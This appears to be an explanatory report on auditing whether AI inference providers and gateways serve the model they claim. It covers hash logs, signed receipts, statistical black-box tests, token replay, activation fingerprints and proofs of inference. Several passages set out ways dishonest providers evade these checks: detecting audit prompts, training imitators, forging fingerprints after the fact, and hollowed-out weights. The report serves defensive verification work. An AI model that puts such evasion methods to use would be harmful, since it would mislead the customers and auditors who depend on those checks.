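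To check that record 3 belongs to a chain ending in 45, an auditor needs every later record, or at least each one's hash. A Merkle tree reduces this work by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, remains. If we treat each record above as its own hash and combine pairs with the same toy formula, records 11 and 21 give 34, records 32 and 11 give 40, and those two results give a root of 89. After the engineer's change, the second pair gives 30 and the root becomes 79.

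To check record 3 against the original root, the auditor needs only the record, its neighbour's hash (11) and the other pair's result (34). For a log of a million records, the auditor would need about 20 hashes. The insurer can therefore prove that one call is in the log without disclosing the other claimants' records.

Someone outside the insurer still has to hold the root. The insurer could send a new root every hour to a transparency log, which is a public, append-only Merkle tree run by another organisation. Independent witnesses check that each new version of the log still contains all the earlier entries, and they compare the versions they received so that the operator can't show different versions to different people. Public logs of this kind already record website certificates. Sending a root costs very little and reveals no claim data, but an engineer would still have up to an hour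 to change a record before the insurer sent its root.

The tree can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. If the gateway had reported Germany for a call that ran in Ireland, the insurer would have recorded 31 from the start, the root would have been 79, and every later check would have succeeded. The tree also can't reveal a call that nobody logged, so the insurer needs the proxy's records and the invoice as well.

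### One call with AEX receipts

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way for gateways and providers to sign a record of what they did with each call. AEX, or Attestation Extension, adds an unsigned field to the request to ask for an attestation and a signed field to the response to carry it. The rest of both formats is unchanged. Suppose one of the insurer's sub-agents uses AEX when asking for a summary of a medical report.

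The sub-agent asks for an attestation and adds a random number. It can also ask for an error if the service can't provide the attestation, so the gateway doesn't silently return an unsigned answer. It then computes a request commitment, a hash of the request in a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference. The random number stops outsiders from identifying a short request by hashing likely guesses. The commitment can cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, it also covers which of those fields were missing, so the gateway can't fill one in undetected.

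The gateway adds the insurer's standard instructions to the request and signs a receipt containing commitments to the request before and after the change. If several intermediaries change the request, each signs a receipt, and each "after" value must match the "before" value in the next receipt. The last "after" value identifies the request the model received, at least according to the signers.

The inference provider generates the summary and signs a source-output receipt, which links a hash of the complete original output to the request. If the gateway then removes a patient's name, it signs another receipt with hashes of the output before and after the change. The gateway also signs a final attestation that contains all the receipts. The sub-agent recalculates the hashes of the request it sent and the answer it received, checks every signature, and confirms that the receipts link the request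 to the answer. It doesn't need to see the versions in between.

Models often send answers in pieces as they generate them, and AEX joins the pieces in a hash chain:

new chain value = SHA-256(previous chain value, followed by the hash of the new piece)

The chain starts from the request commitments, and each piece's hash includes its position. Deleting, inserting or reordering pieces therefore changes the final value. If the provider's stream arrives unchanged, the provider can sign checkpoints, and the sub-agent can trust everything up to the last checkpoint even if the connection breaks. If the gateway alters the stream, AEX forbids checkpoints, and the sub-agent can't verify anything until the answer is complete, so acting on a partial answer would mean acting on unverified text.

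Guan built a prototype that used a simulator in place of the model provider. All 100 benchmark runs verified successfully, and the median checking time was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of call. Checking therefore seems to add negligible delay, but all the software ran on one machine, and no outside company had to agree to sign anything. The insurer could get the full set of receipts only if both the gateway and the inference provider adopted AEX.

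A dishonest gateway could still run a cheap model itself, leave out the source-output receipt and sign the final attestation. The insurer should therefore reject any response without a receipt from an approved provider, which the gateway can't forge without that provider's key. But the gateway could also obtain a genuine receipt, replace the whole answer and sign the replacement as an ordinary change. AEX shows that the gateway signed for a change but doesn't establish whether the change was reasonable.

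A dishonest provider could run a smaller model, run it in another country or pass the work to another company, and then sign the result. Guan says that AEX doesn't prove which weights or hardware produced an answer, or that there were no hidden prompts. Signing in protected hardware would help only if the insurer could also verify what software that hardware was running. Otherwise, the receipts mainly establish responsibility. In the common response format, the signed output includes the model name that the provider returned, so if the insurer later found that another model had answered, it could prove that the provider had signed a false statement.

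## Testing from outside whether the named model answers

To test whether the named model answered, an auditor can send prompts to the endpoint and compare the replies with what that model would write. The test doesn't require the provider's help. Researchers call it black-box auditing because the auditor sees only the prompts and the replies.

A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time, and two different models can give the same answer. The auditor therefore has to collect many responses and test statistically whether the named model could plausibly have produced the whole batch. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the probability that it flags a provider that has substituted another model. An auditor needs both figures to judge a test, because a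 test that flagged every provider would have perfect power.

The auditor also needs genuine output from the named model. This can come from a local copy if the model is open-weight, or from the developer's service if the model is closed-weight and the auditor is testing a reseller or gateway. If the insurer buys the parent agent's model directly from its developer, the auditor has no independent source to compare its output with. These tests are therefore mainly useful for the sub-agents' 600,000 calls.

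### Early tests and their weaknesses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing in 2024. The auditor collects responses to the same prompts from the endpoint and from the reference, then measures how often two responses have the same token in the same position. If responses agree more within each group than across the groups, the two sources probably differ. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the responses between the groups and recalculates. According to *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. A flag showed that an endpoint's text didn't match Meta's weights, but didn't identify the cause.

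*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this and simpler methods against providers that might be hiding which model they ran. When asked what it was, a model gave at best its family and developer, and a hidden instruction to claim another name usually worked. Software trained to recognise a model's style was about 50% accurate at telling a model from its own 8-bit version, the same as guessing. Ordinary ability tests did little better. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.

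Model Equality Testing could detect 8-bit versions of large models when the provider used them for every response. When the provider used them for only 20% of responses, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

Some services also return the probability that the model gave each token. Cai and colleagues considered these values the strongest evidence that software alone could provide, because even small changes to the weights alter them. But the values also vary with the hardware and serving software, and in March 2025 neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock returned them. Even with randomness turned off, text from commercial services never exactly matched text from a local copy of the model across 100 prompts, so any check that replays a response token by token has to tolerate small differences. The researchers concluded that no software method was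 reliable against a determined provider and suggested using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a processor, instead.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to make the auditor's prompts harder to spot by using ordinary prompts and requesting only one response to each. A local copy of the named model answers each prompt 100 times, and the auditor orders all 101 responses by how highly the named model ranks their tokens. If the provider runs the same model, its response is equally likely to land at any position from 1 to 101. Over many prompts, its positions should spread evenly, while those of a different model tend to bunch together. A test with 100 prompts needs 100 calls to the provider and 10,000 responses from the local copy.

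### Why honest providers can fail

These tests compare an endpoint with one reference set-up, but honest providers run the same model in different ways, which changes the text it produces. They may choose a different temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. They may also apply penalties for repetition or add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the customer's request.

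Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, ran five open-weight models with and without a system prompt and kept everything else the same, so every flag was a false alarm. They tried three system prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, Model Equality Testing flagged 10 and the rank-based test flagged 8. With the single space, Model Equality Testing flagged three of the five models.

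Providers do make changes like these. When the same team scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, token counts at 44% of them didn't fit the model's official prompt format, and some of those endpoints were adding hidden system prompts. An insurer that drops a supplier because of one of these tests could easily drop an honest one.

An auditor can avoid such mistakes by listing all the acceptable ways to run the model and flagging an endpoint only if its text fits none of them. A longer list makes the test less able to detect a substitute model, since the substitute's responses have more chances to pass as acceptable.

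### API-TAIL step by step

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of that power in *API-TAIL*, an October preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. Their starting point is that a different temperature or system prompt shifts all of an endpoint's responses, whereas a provider that substitutes another model on a tenth of requests produces a few responses that look odd beside the rest.

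The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs each response through a local copy of the named model, which gives the probability of every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. The auditor compares each token's surprisal with the average that the model would produce at that point and combines the results into one score for the response:

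z(T) = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(sum of the surprisal's variance at each token)

T is the temperature at which the auditor calculates the probabilities. If the named model wrote the response at that temperature, z should usually be close to 0 and rarely exceed 3.

In an invented example, a response has 30 tokens, and the model chooses each one from two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The model should choose the less likely option about three times. If the response contains eight of these less likely choices, z is about 3.04.

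A response with eight of the less likely choices might be normal if the provider runs the model at a higher temperature. The auditor therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the z scores of all 200 responses sum closest to zero. If the batch fits a temperature of 1.5, the less likely choice should appear between five and six times per response, and the response with eight has a z of only about 1.1. If the batch fits a temperature of 1, that response is still unusual.

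The auditor then counts the responses with z above 3. Honest endpoints produce a few of these too, so the auditor sets a threshold by running the named model locally in 16 to 19 acceptable set-ups, with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each set-up, they simulate many honest audits and find the count that no more than 5% of them exceed. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and the auditor flags any endpoint whose count exceeds it.

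### How well API-TAIL worked

The team collected 143,955 responses for about $30. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and Gemma-4-31B-it from Google, through 26 OpenRouter endpoints that they classed as honest. They also sampled six models that a dishonest provider might substitute. Some tests used answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, while others used answers of up to 400 tokens with the provider's normal settings, as a customer would see them.

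The researchers simulated audits of 200 requests by drawing from these collections. To simulate a dishonest provider, they mixed responses from a substitute model with responses from the named model, which they had run on their own machines. The table shows the results when about 10% of the responses came from the substitute. For Qwen, the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, run by an outside provider. For Gemma, it was a cheaper model from the same family.

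| Named model and answers | Threshold | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

On the short answers, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test both had zero power with the same number of requests. The researchers had adapted the two tests and set their thresholds to allow for the same range of acceptable set-ups, which probably explains most of the loss of power. But when they ran Model Equality Testing on Qwen with sampling closer to its original design, it had zero power even at 25% substitution.

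Across all the substitutes, API-TAIL had power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations. It detected models from other families most easily and the previous release of Qwen least easily. Doubling the audit from 200 to 400 requests raised the power for that release from 0.33 to 0.62 on short answers and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones. If the provider substituted on only 5% of requests, the power with 200 requests was 0.09 on short answers and 0.19 on long ones.

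API-TAIL almost never caught Qwen3.6-27B as a substitute when its long answers came from its developer's own platform instead of the outside provider. Power was at most 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic substituted. The model had the same name in both cases, so how a provider runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it chooses, and an auditor can't know either in advance.

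The false-alarm rates also depend on which endpoints the researchers counted as honest. They sorted endpoints using the providers' descriptions and a short check that the temperature setting worked, so nobody independently confirmed which model the 26 endpoints ran. They excluded from the honest group any endpoint that used 4-bit weights, documented its own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. API-TAIL flagged one of the excluded endpoints, which had a documented system prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones.

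The false-alarm rate also depends on which set-ups the auditor lists as acceptable. When the list left out penalties, the rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. An auditor whose list omits something honest providers commonly do could therefore wrongly accuse the company that made the model.

Mei and colleagues count compressed versions of a model as acceptable set-ups, so API-TAIL is a poor test of numerical precision. It flagged the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints in no more than 0.3% of audits. An insurer that had paid for a 16-bit model and received a 4-bit one would probably not find out from this test.

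### How much to trust a flag

The probability that a flag is right depends on how common substitution is. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 providers, and 100 of them send a tenth of their traffic to a substitute model. With short Qwen answers, API-TAIL would flag 33 of those 100. At a false-alarm rate of 0.035, it would also flag about 31.5 of the 900 honest providers, so only about 51% of its flags would be right.

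With long answers, the test would flag 69 of the providers that substitute another model and about two honest ones, so a flag would be right about 97% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from the lower false-alarm rate. If the power had stayed at 0.33 and only the false-alarm rate had fallen to 0.002, a flag would still have been right about 95% of the time.

The 51% figure is pessimistic because 0.035 was the rate at the worst of the 17 Qwen endpoints. Their average was about 0.004, and at that rate a flag from the short-answer test would be right about 90% of the time. An auditor testing a single provider doesn't know whether that provider is closer to the average endpoint or the worst one, so it's safer to report both the 51% and 90% figures.

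A pass is limited evidence that a provider is running the named model. If 10% of providers were substituting another model before testing, about 7% of those that passed the short-answer test would still be substituting, as would about 3% of those that passed the long-answer test.

The assumption that 10% of providers substitute another model is invented, and the true share probably varies greatly between parts of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study by Yage Zhang and others, looked at 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Wang and colleagues report that the study tested 24 endpoints, mainly with LLMmap, and that 45.8% failed the identity check. LLMmap is a tool that recognises models from their answers to a few chosen prompts. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

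Those 24 endpoints came from only three resellers, so 45.8% isn't a reliable estimate for resellers in general. But if nearly half of the endpoints an auditor suspected did substitute another model on a tenth of their traffic, even a flag from the weaker short-answer test would be correct about 89% of the time. An auditor should therefore give a flag more weight at an unknown reseller than at a large cloud company with a signed contract.

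### Fingerprints from random answers

API-TAIL requires a local copy of the model. Two other methods need only genuine responses to compare against, so an auditor can use them on closed-weight models that a gateway resells. Both rely on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

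Bruckner used ten simple requests, such as naming a random colour or flipping a coin, each in four languages. A model's answers to all 40 form its fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, he scored the difference in answer frequencies for each request from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and averaged the scores. He collected 326,047 responses from 165 models for $34.44. Two samples from the same model typically differed by 0.140, and samples from different models by 0.463.

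An auditor can set a cut-off between these values. At the cut-off where false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. Using only eight of the 40 requests, which takes about 120 calls, raised both rates to 10.6%. These rates are too high to accuse a provider with confidence. If 10% of providers substituted another model on every request, a flag from a test with 7.3% error rates would be right only about 59% of the time. But an audit costs at most a few cents, so the insurer could use the method regularly to decide which endpoints to examine more closely.

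Changing the provider also changes the fingerprint. Fingerprints of the same model at two providers typically differed by 0.227, and in 10 of 34 comparisons the difference was large enough to look like a different model. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which Writer sells as its own model, had a fingerprint that differed from that of an open-weight Qwen model by only 0.141, about as much as two samples from one model. He presents this as a statistical finding and doesn't accuse Writer of wrongdoing.

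The method doesn't cover models that always reason before they answer, because their final word comes from a different process. Bruckner excluded these models, so the method is of limited use for agents that run on them.

Zhang and colleagues designed their test, IRIS, for gateways that may substitute another model on only some requests. The auditor requests short random strings, such as a sequence of digits, and IRIS takes 179 measurements of each, including how often each symbol appears and how long its runs of repeated symbols are. Software trained on known models then estimates the probability that the named model wrote the string. An unusually low probability counts as a "tell". Before contacting the gateway, the auditor runs a small trial on known models to work out how many requests the audit will need.

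The proportion of tells also gives an estimate of how much traffic the gateway diverts:

substituted share = (observed tell rate − named model's tell rate) ÷ (substitute's tell rate − named model's tell rate)

If 2% of the named model's strings are tells, 62% of the substitute's are, and the auditor observes 14%, the gateway is substituting on about 20% of requests. When the substitute isn't among the models the software covers, the auditor can calculate only a minimum for that share.

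The team simulated gateways with real responses from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 requests and 30% substitution, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. The power figure excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, which the team set aside because the models were too alike. Many of these pairs were models from the same family, where a provider might well look for a cheap replacement. If IRIS caught no substitutions in the 54 excluded pairs, its average power over all 272 would be about 0.68.

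The team measured the false-alarm rate by comparing an endpoint with itself, which leaves out differences between providers. When they compared different providers of the same open-weight model, IRIS told them apart in 14 of 15 cases because of differences in precision and serving software. An auditor who used one honest provider as the reference for another could therefore get many false alarms even though both ran the same model.

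A gateway makes all these tests harder by mixing providers. If the insurer's gateway divided calls equally between eight providers and one of them always substituted another model, only 12.5% of the responses would come from the substitute. The auditor should test each provider separately if the gateway allows it, because the dishonest provider's responses would then all come from the substitute. The auditor would still need to test with normal routing, since the gateway itself might substitute a model.

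### Endpoints that return only tool calls

Agents often receive no ordinary text, because the service may return only a tool's name and inputs when a model calls a tool. This leaves text-based tests with little to compare. AgentProv, a test by Wang and colleagues, instead examines which tool the model chooses when several do the same job. For example, it asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers three calendar tools with different names. Models choose consistently between such tools, apparently because of their training.

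The auditor uses 20 such tasks and sends each 50 times, changing the order of the tools so that a tendency to pick the first one doesn't affect the result. They record how often the endpoint and the reference chose each tool, then add up the squared differences between the frequencies. As in Model Equality Testing, shuffling the responses between the two sets shows how large a total could arise by chance. The 1,000 requests usually cost well under a dollar.

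In tests on 36 open-weight models, AgentProv told all 630 pairs apart and never flagged a model compared with itself. The text-based tests also told all the pairs apart, so AgentProv's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. In the system-prompt experiment, it flagged 1 of 15 cases, while Model Equality Testing flagged 10. It also accepted all nine OpenAI models that the team bought through OpenRouter. These results carry more weight than usual for a new test because *AgentProv* is a paper for EMNLP, a peer-reviewed conference, while several rival papers are preprints.

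AgentProv accepted seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models, while the rank-based test accepted two and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Token counts suggested that five of the endpoints had hidden system prompts, which could explain much of the disagreement. Nobody outside the providers knows which models the endpoints ran, so the results don't show which test was right.

AgentProv is much weaker against partial substitution. When the team replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the test detected the swap when it affected 60% of requests but not when it affected 50%. For GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it detected substitution at 70% but not at 60%. To avoid detection, a provider would have to serve the real model often enough to limit its savings, as Wang and colleagues argue, but saving money on half its requests is still a good reason to cheat. For the insurer,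 a pass from AgentProv would mainly rule out a provider that substitutes on most requests.

### Faults that come and go

A provider may run the right model most of the time and something different on a few of its machines. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, therefore measures typical and extreme differences separately. For typical differences, it sends 600 requests for one token each and compares the answers with the probabilities that the developer's own service reports. For extreme differences, it collects 20 long responses and examines those that fit the developer's model worst.

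Of seven tested services that offered a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's own passed the test of typical differences and the six from outside providers failed it. As with the other tests, a failure doesn't show whether the provider changed the model, the precision or the software.

The two measures sometimes ranked providers differently. The provider StreamLake had the lowest median difference on long responses but some of the most extreme individual ones. At DigitalOcean, which had the most extreme responses of all, an agent completed 82.6% of the tasks that relied on the model least and only 13.6% of those that relied on it most. Occasional bad responses could explain this, because a long task has more points at which one could cause a failure. But long tasks also tend to be harder, and Wu and colleagues ran the agent tasks and the audit at different times. They call the link between extreme responses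 and failed tasks exploratory.

Their results suggest spreading an audit over days or weeks, because an auditor who sends 200 requests in ten minutes may reach only the machines that happen to be working properly.

### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. It can also train a substitute to imitate the named model's answers to known tests. Every method here is vulnerable to both tactics to some degree, and publishing the prompts makes both easier.

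The researchers mostly reply that auditors should make their prompts varied and ordinary. Zhu and colleagues use prompts that resemble normal traffic. Bruckner argues that there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, and that a provider able to imitate every answer would nearly be running the real model. His argument depends on a fingerprint staying the same when the auditor rewords the request, which he hasn't yet tested. Wang and colleagues have some experimental support for their advice to keep fresh prompts in reserve. A substitute they trained to imitate another model passed the test on its training prompts but failed on new ones.

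Wu and colleagues are less optimistic, because secret prompts can leak and a provider may recognise the general type of question even when the wording is new. They accept that no test of behaviour can catch a provider that perfectly separates audit requests from other requests.

The insurer could partly avoid this problem by testing calls its agents have already made. API-TAIL works on ordinary prompts and needs only one response to each, so an auditor could in principle draw 200 calls from the insurer's log and score those. The provider could not have recognised these calls as part of an audit. The insurer would need to have kept the full prompts and responses, including any instructions the gateway added. The auditor would also have to set a new threshold, because the published ones come from English and Chinese conversations, code and mathematics, while the insurer's sub-agents read German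 medical reports.

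## Checking a response by re-running the model or by cryptographic proof

An auditor who has a copy of the model can run a logged prompt and response through it and check, token by token, whether the model would have produced that text. If only the provider has the weights, the provider can attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the response, which a customer can check without seeing the weights. The text-only tests needed a large batch of responses to give a result, and API-TAIL almost never detected a 4-bit model. Re-running the model or proving its output gives much more detailed evidence about each call, but someone has to hold the weights or do the computation for a proof.

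### Why the same model can give different text

Even an honest provider's response often differs from the one a trusted copy of the model gives to the same prompt, so the simplest check, comparing the two texts, is unreliable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen-3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times with the same software and got 80 different responses. The experimenters had turned randomness off, so the model should have picked its most probable token every time.

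The differences come from rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

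A model does billions of these additions, and servers don't always do them in the same order. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the software splits up the sums, as do the chip and the software version. Mixture-of-experts models can vary for another reason. They use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token, and because each expert has limited capacity, other customers' requests can affect which experts a token gets.

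Most of these differences are too small to change the chosen token. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the response may then differ too.

Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that gives identical results whatever the batch, provided that the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. An auditor could then require an exact match. But the provider would have to run that software, and it may be slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports on Verde, a system in which several parties run the same request and at least one must be honest. Verde's fixed-order software slows a model running at 32-bit precision on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, by 58 to 98%.

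### Scoring each token with Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues instead accept small numerical differences and check whether such differences could explain the provider's tokens. Their method, Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), relies on how serving software makes random choices.

The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Most serving software then adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates those random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a provider and an auditor who use the same seed get the same numbers and should nearly always pick the same token.

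The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's response through their own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position without writing a new response. Each comparison uses the provider's preceding text, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. The pass is also fairly quick, because a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

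At each position, the auditor calculates a gap:

gap = highest total of any token − total of the provider's token, where total = logit + temperature × random number

In this invented example, one of the insurer's sub-agents is choosing the next word of a recommendation at a temperature of 1.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Gap if the provider returned this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
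| approve | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| refer | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| reject | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

If the response contains "refer", the gap is zero. If it contains "approve", rounding must have shifted the two logits by 0.4 relative to each other, and "reject" would require an even larger shift. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large ones so that no single token dominates. As with API-TAIL, the auditor sets the threshold by running the named model in every set-up they consider acceptable, which here includes different types of chip.

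In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the provider had compressed the model to 4 bits, 300 output tokens were enough to reach an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a batch from a rule-breaking provider scores higher than one from an honest provider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The sub-agents' responses in the insurer's hypothetical invoice average 300 tokens, so under similar conditions a single response could expose a 4-bit model.

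The researchers also tried subtler changes on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With Llama, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of earlier tokens, a wrong seed, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The temperature change was harder to detect with Qwen, a mixture-of-experts model, because the researchers had accepted two types of GPU as honest, and differences between the GPUs made honest scores vary more. When the provider and the auditor used the same type of GPU, the results for Qwen were about as good as those for Llama.

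The insurer would have to agree with its provider on the seeds and the method of choosing tokens. It wouldn't need to at a temperature of 0, because the random numbers are multiplied by the temperature and so have no effect. An auditor can therefore send temperature-0 prompts to any provider of an open-weight model and replay the responses without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in a small case study of outside companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

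As with API-TAIL, the auditor can use logged calls instead of test prompts that the provider might recognise. Without an agreed seed, this works only for calls the agents made at a temperature of 0. The log must also include any instructions the gateway added, or an honest provider could fail the check.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Other methods require the provider to send a little extra data with each response. Before a model produces its logits, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. In TOPLOC, the provider encodes the 128 largest activations from the model's last hidden layer, along with their positions, as a polynomial to save space. The resulting fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For the insurer's 600,000 sub-agent calls, at 300 output tokens each, that comes to about 1.5 gigabytes a quarter.

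The auditor runs the prompt and response through a trusted copy of the model, computes the same activations and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. Neither side has to share a seed. The provider should send a fingerprint with every response, before the auditor chooses which calls to check, so that it commits to all of them.

TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, and according to Karvonen and colleagues it fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. It detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, and across six combinations of model and set-up it needed 25 to 75% less data than existing methods to detect changes equally well. These results come from the method's developers, so an independent test would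 be useful.

SVIP trains a small model on the activations to recognise their source. Song reports a miss rate below 5% and a false alarm rate below 3%. At exactly those rates, if one provider in ten were substituting another model, about 78% of flags would be correct.

A more basic weakness of fingerprints is that a provider could write the response with a cheap model, then run the named model once over the finished text to produce a perfect fingerprint. Even with the cost of that extra pass, this could save money, because reading text costs less than writing it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe a matching fingerprint as proof that the named model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Token-DiFR closes this loophole when the seed is fixed, because a cheap model would often choose a different token from the one the named model should produce with that seed.

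All these methods require the auditor to have the weights and the full prompt, so they suit the sub-agents' open-weight model. The developer of the parent agent's closed-weight model could use Token-DiFR to check a cloud company that resells the model. If the insurer buys directly from the developer, the developer would be auditing itself, unless it gave an independent evaluator access to the weights.

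### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the private information is the model's weights, and the statement is that those weights produce a particular response to a particular prompt. The process has four steps.

1. **Commit.** The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
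2. **Answer.** The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt and returns the response.
3. **Prove.** The provider computes a proof that the committed weights lead from that prompt to that response.
4. **Verify.** The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the response. This takes an ordinary processor and no access to the weights.

The customer can check the work with far less effort than repeating it because random tests can expose a wrong calculation. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies table A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by table B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and correctly reports the product C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The customer picks two random numbers, say 10 and 3, and multiplies B by the pair (10, 3) to get (68, 94). Multiplying A by (68, 94) gives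 (256, 580). Multiplying C by (10, 3) gives the same result, so C passes.

If the provider had reported 51 instead of 50, the last result would have been 583, and the customer would have noticed. A wrong table can pass only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is very unlikely when they come from a large enough range. For tables with thousands of rows, this check takes thousands of times less work than the multiplication.

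In the example, the customer sees all three tables. In a real proof system, the provider commits to an encoding of its numbers in which changing one number changes a large share of the encoding. The customer can then catch a false number by checking a few random positions, and the provider adds random values to mask what those positions would reveal about the weights. A hash of the provider's commitments determines the positions, so the customer doesn't need to be present to choose them, and the provider can't know them until it has fixed its numbers.

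### FlashProve

Until recently, proofs were far too slow for models of the size that companies rent. Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, in early November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve's technical report compares it with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with about 400 billion weights. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on the same model, so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. This rate is an average over a batch, so a customer would wait longer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint about a rival system, gives FlashProve's time as 223 seconds for a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each.

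Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the prover ran on one H100, a data-centre GPU, with 24 processor cores. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread. The provider needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights. It must renew the commitment after roughly 16 million requests, because the commitment can keep the weights hidden through only a limited number of proofs.

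The proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software on average, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with prompt processing. Writing a response takes more computing time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that writes long responses. It would still be too high for a provider to prove every call at close to today's prices.

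The insurer also couldn't use FlashProve on a typical call, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and the sub-agents' calls average about 2,300 tokens of prompt and response. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models. Song adds that FlashProve doesn't allow for hidden prompts, so a gateway that adds its own instructions would have to disclose them to anyone checking the proof.

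An auditor who receives a FlashProve proof should find out which tokens it covers. By default, a proof covers only the token that follows the text in the window. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, and Ticong reports that this did not measurably affect speed, so a customer has little reason to accept less. Solberg notes that even then, a reply that the provider cut short would pass as complete.

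The proof only links the response to the commitment, so the auditor also needs to know which model's weights the commitment represents. A dishonest provider could commit to a small model, label it as a large one and produce valid proofs for every response. Ticong therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party. For an open-weight model, an auditor could in principle recompute the commitment from the published files, and Sable uses a plain Merkle root for this purpose. For a closed-weight model, the developer or an evaluator with access to the weights has to vouch for it.

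Knowing the model's size doesn't solve this problem either. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider builds a model with the right number of layers and weights but sets many of the weights to zeros or simple patterns. The provider can then skip most of the computation, and the proof is still valid for those weights.

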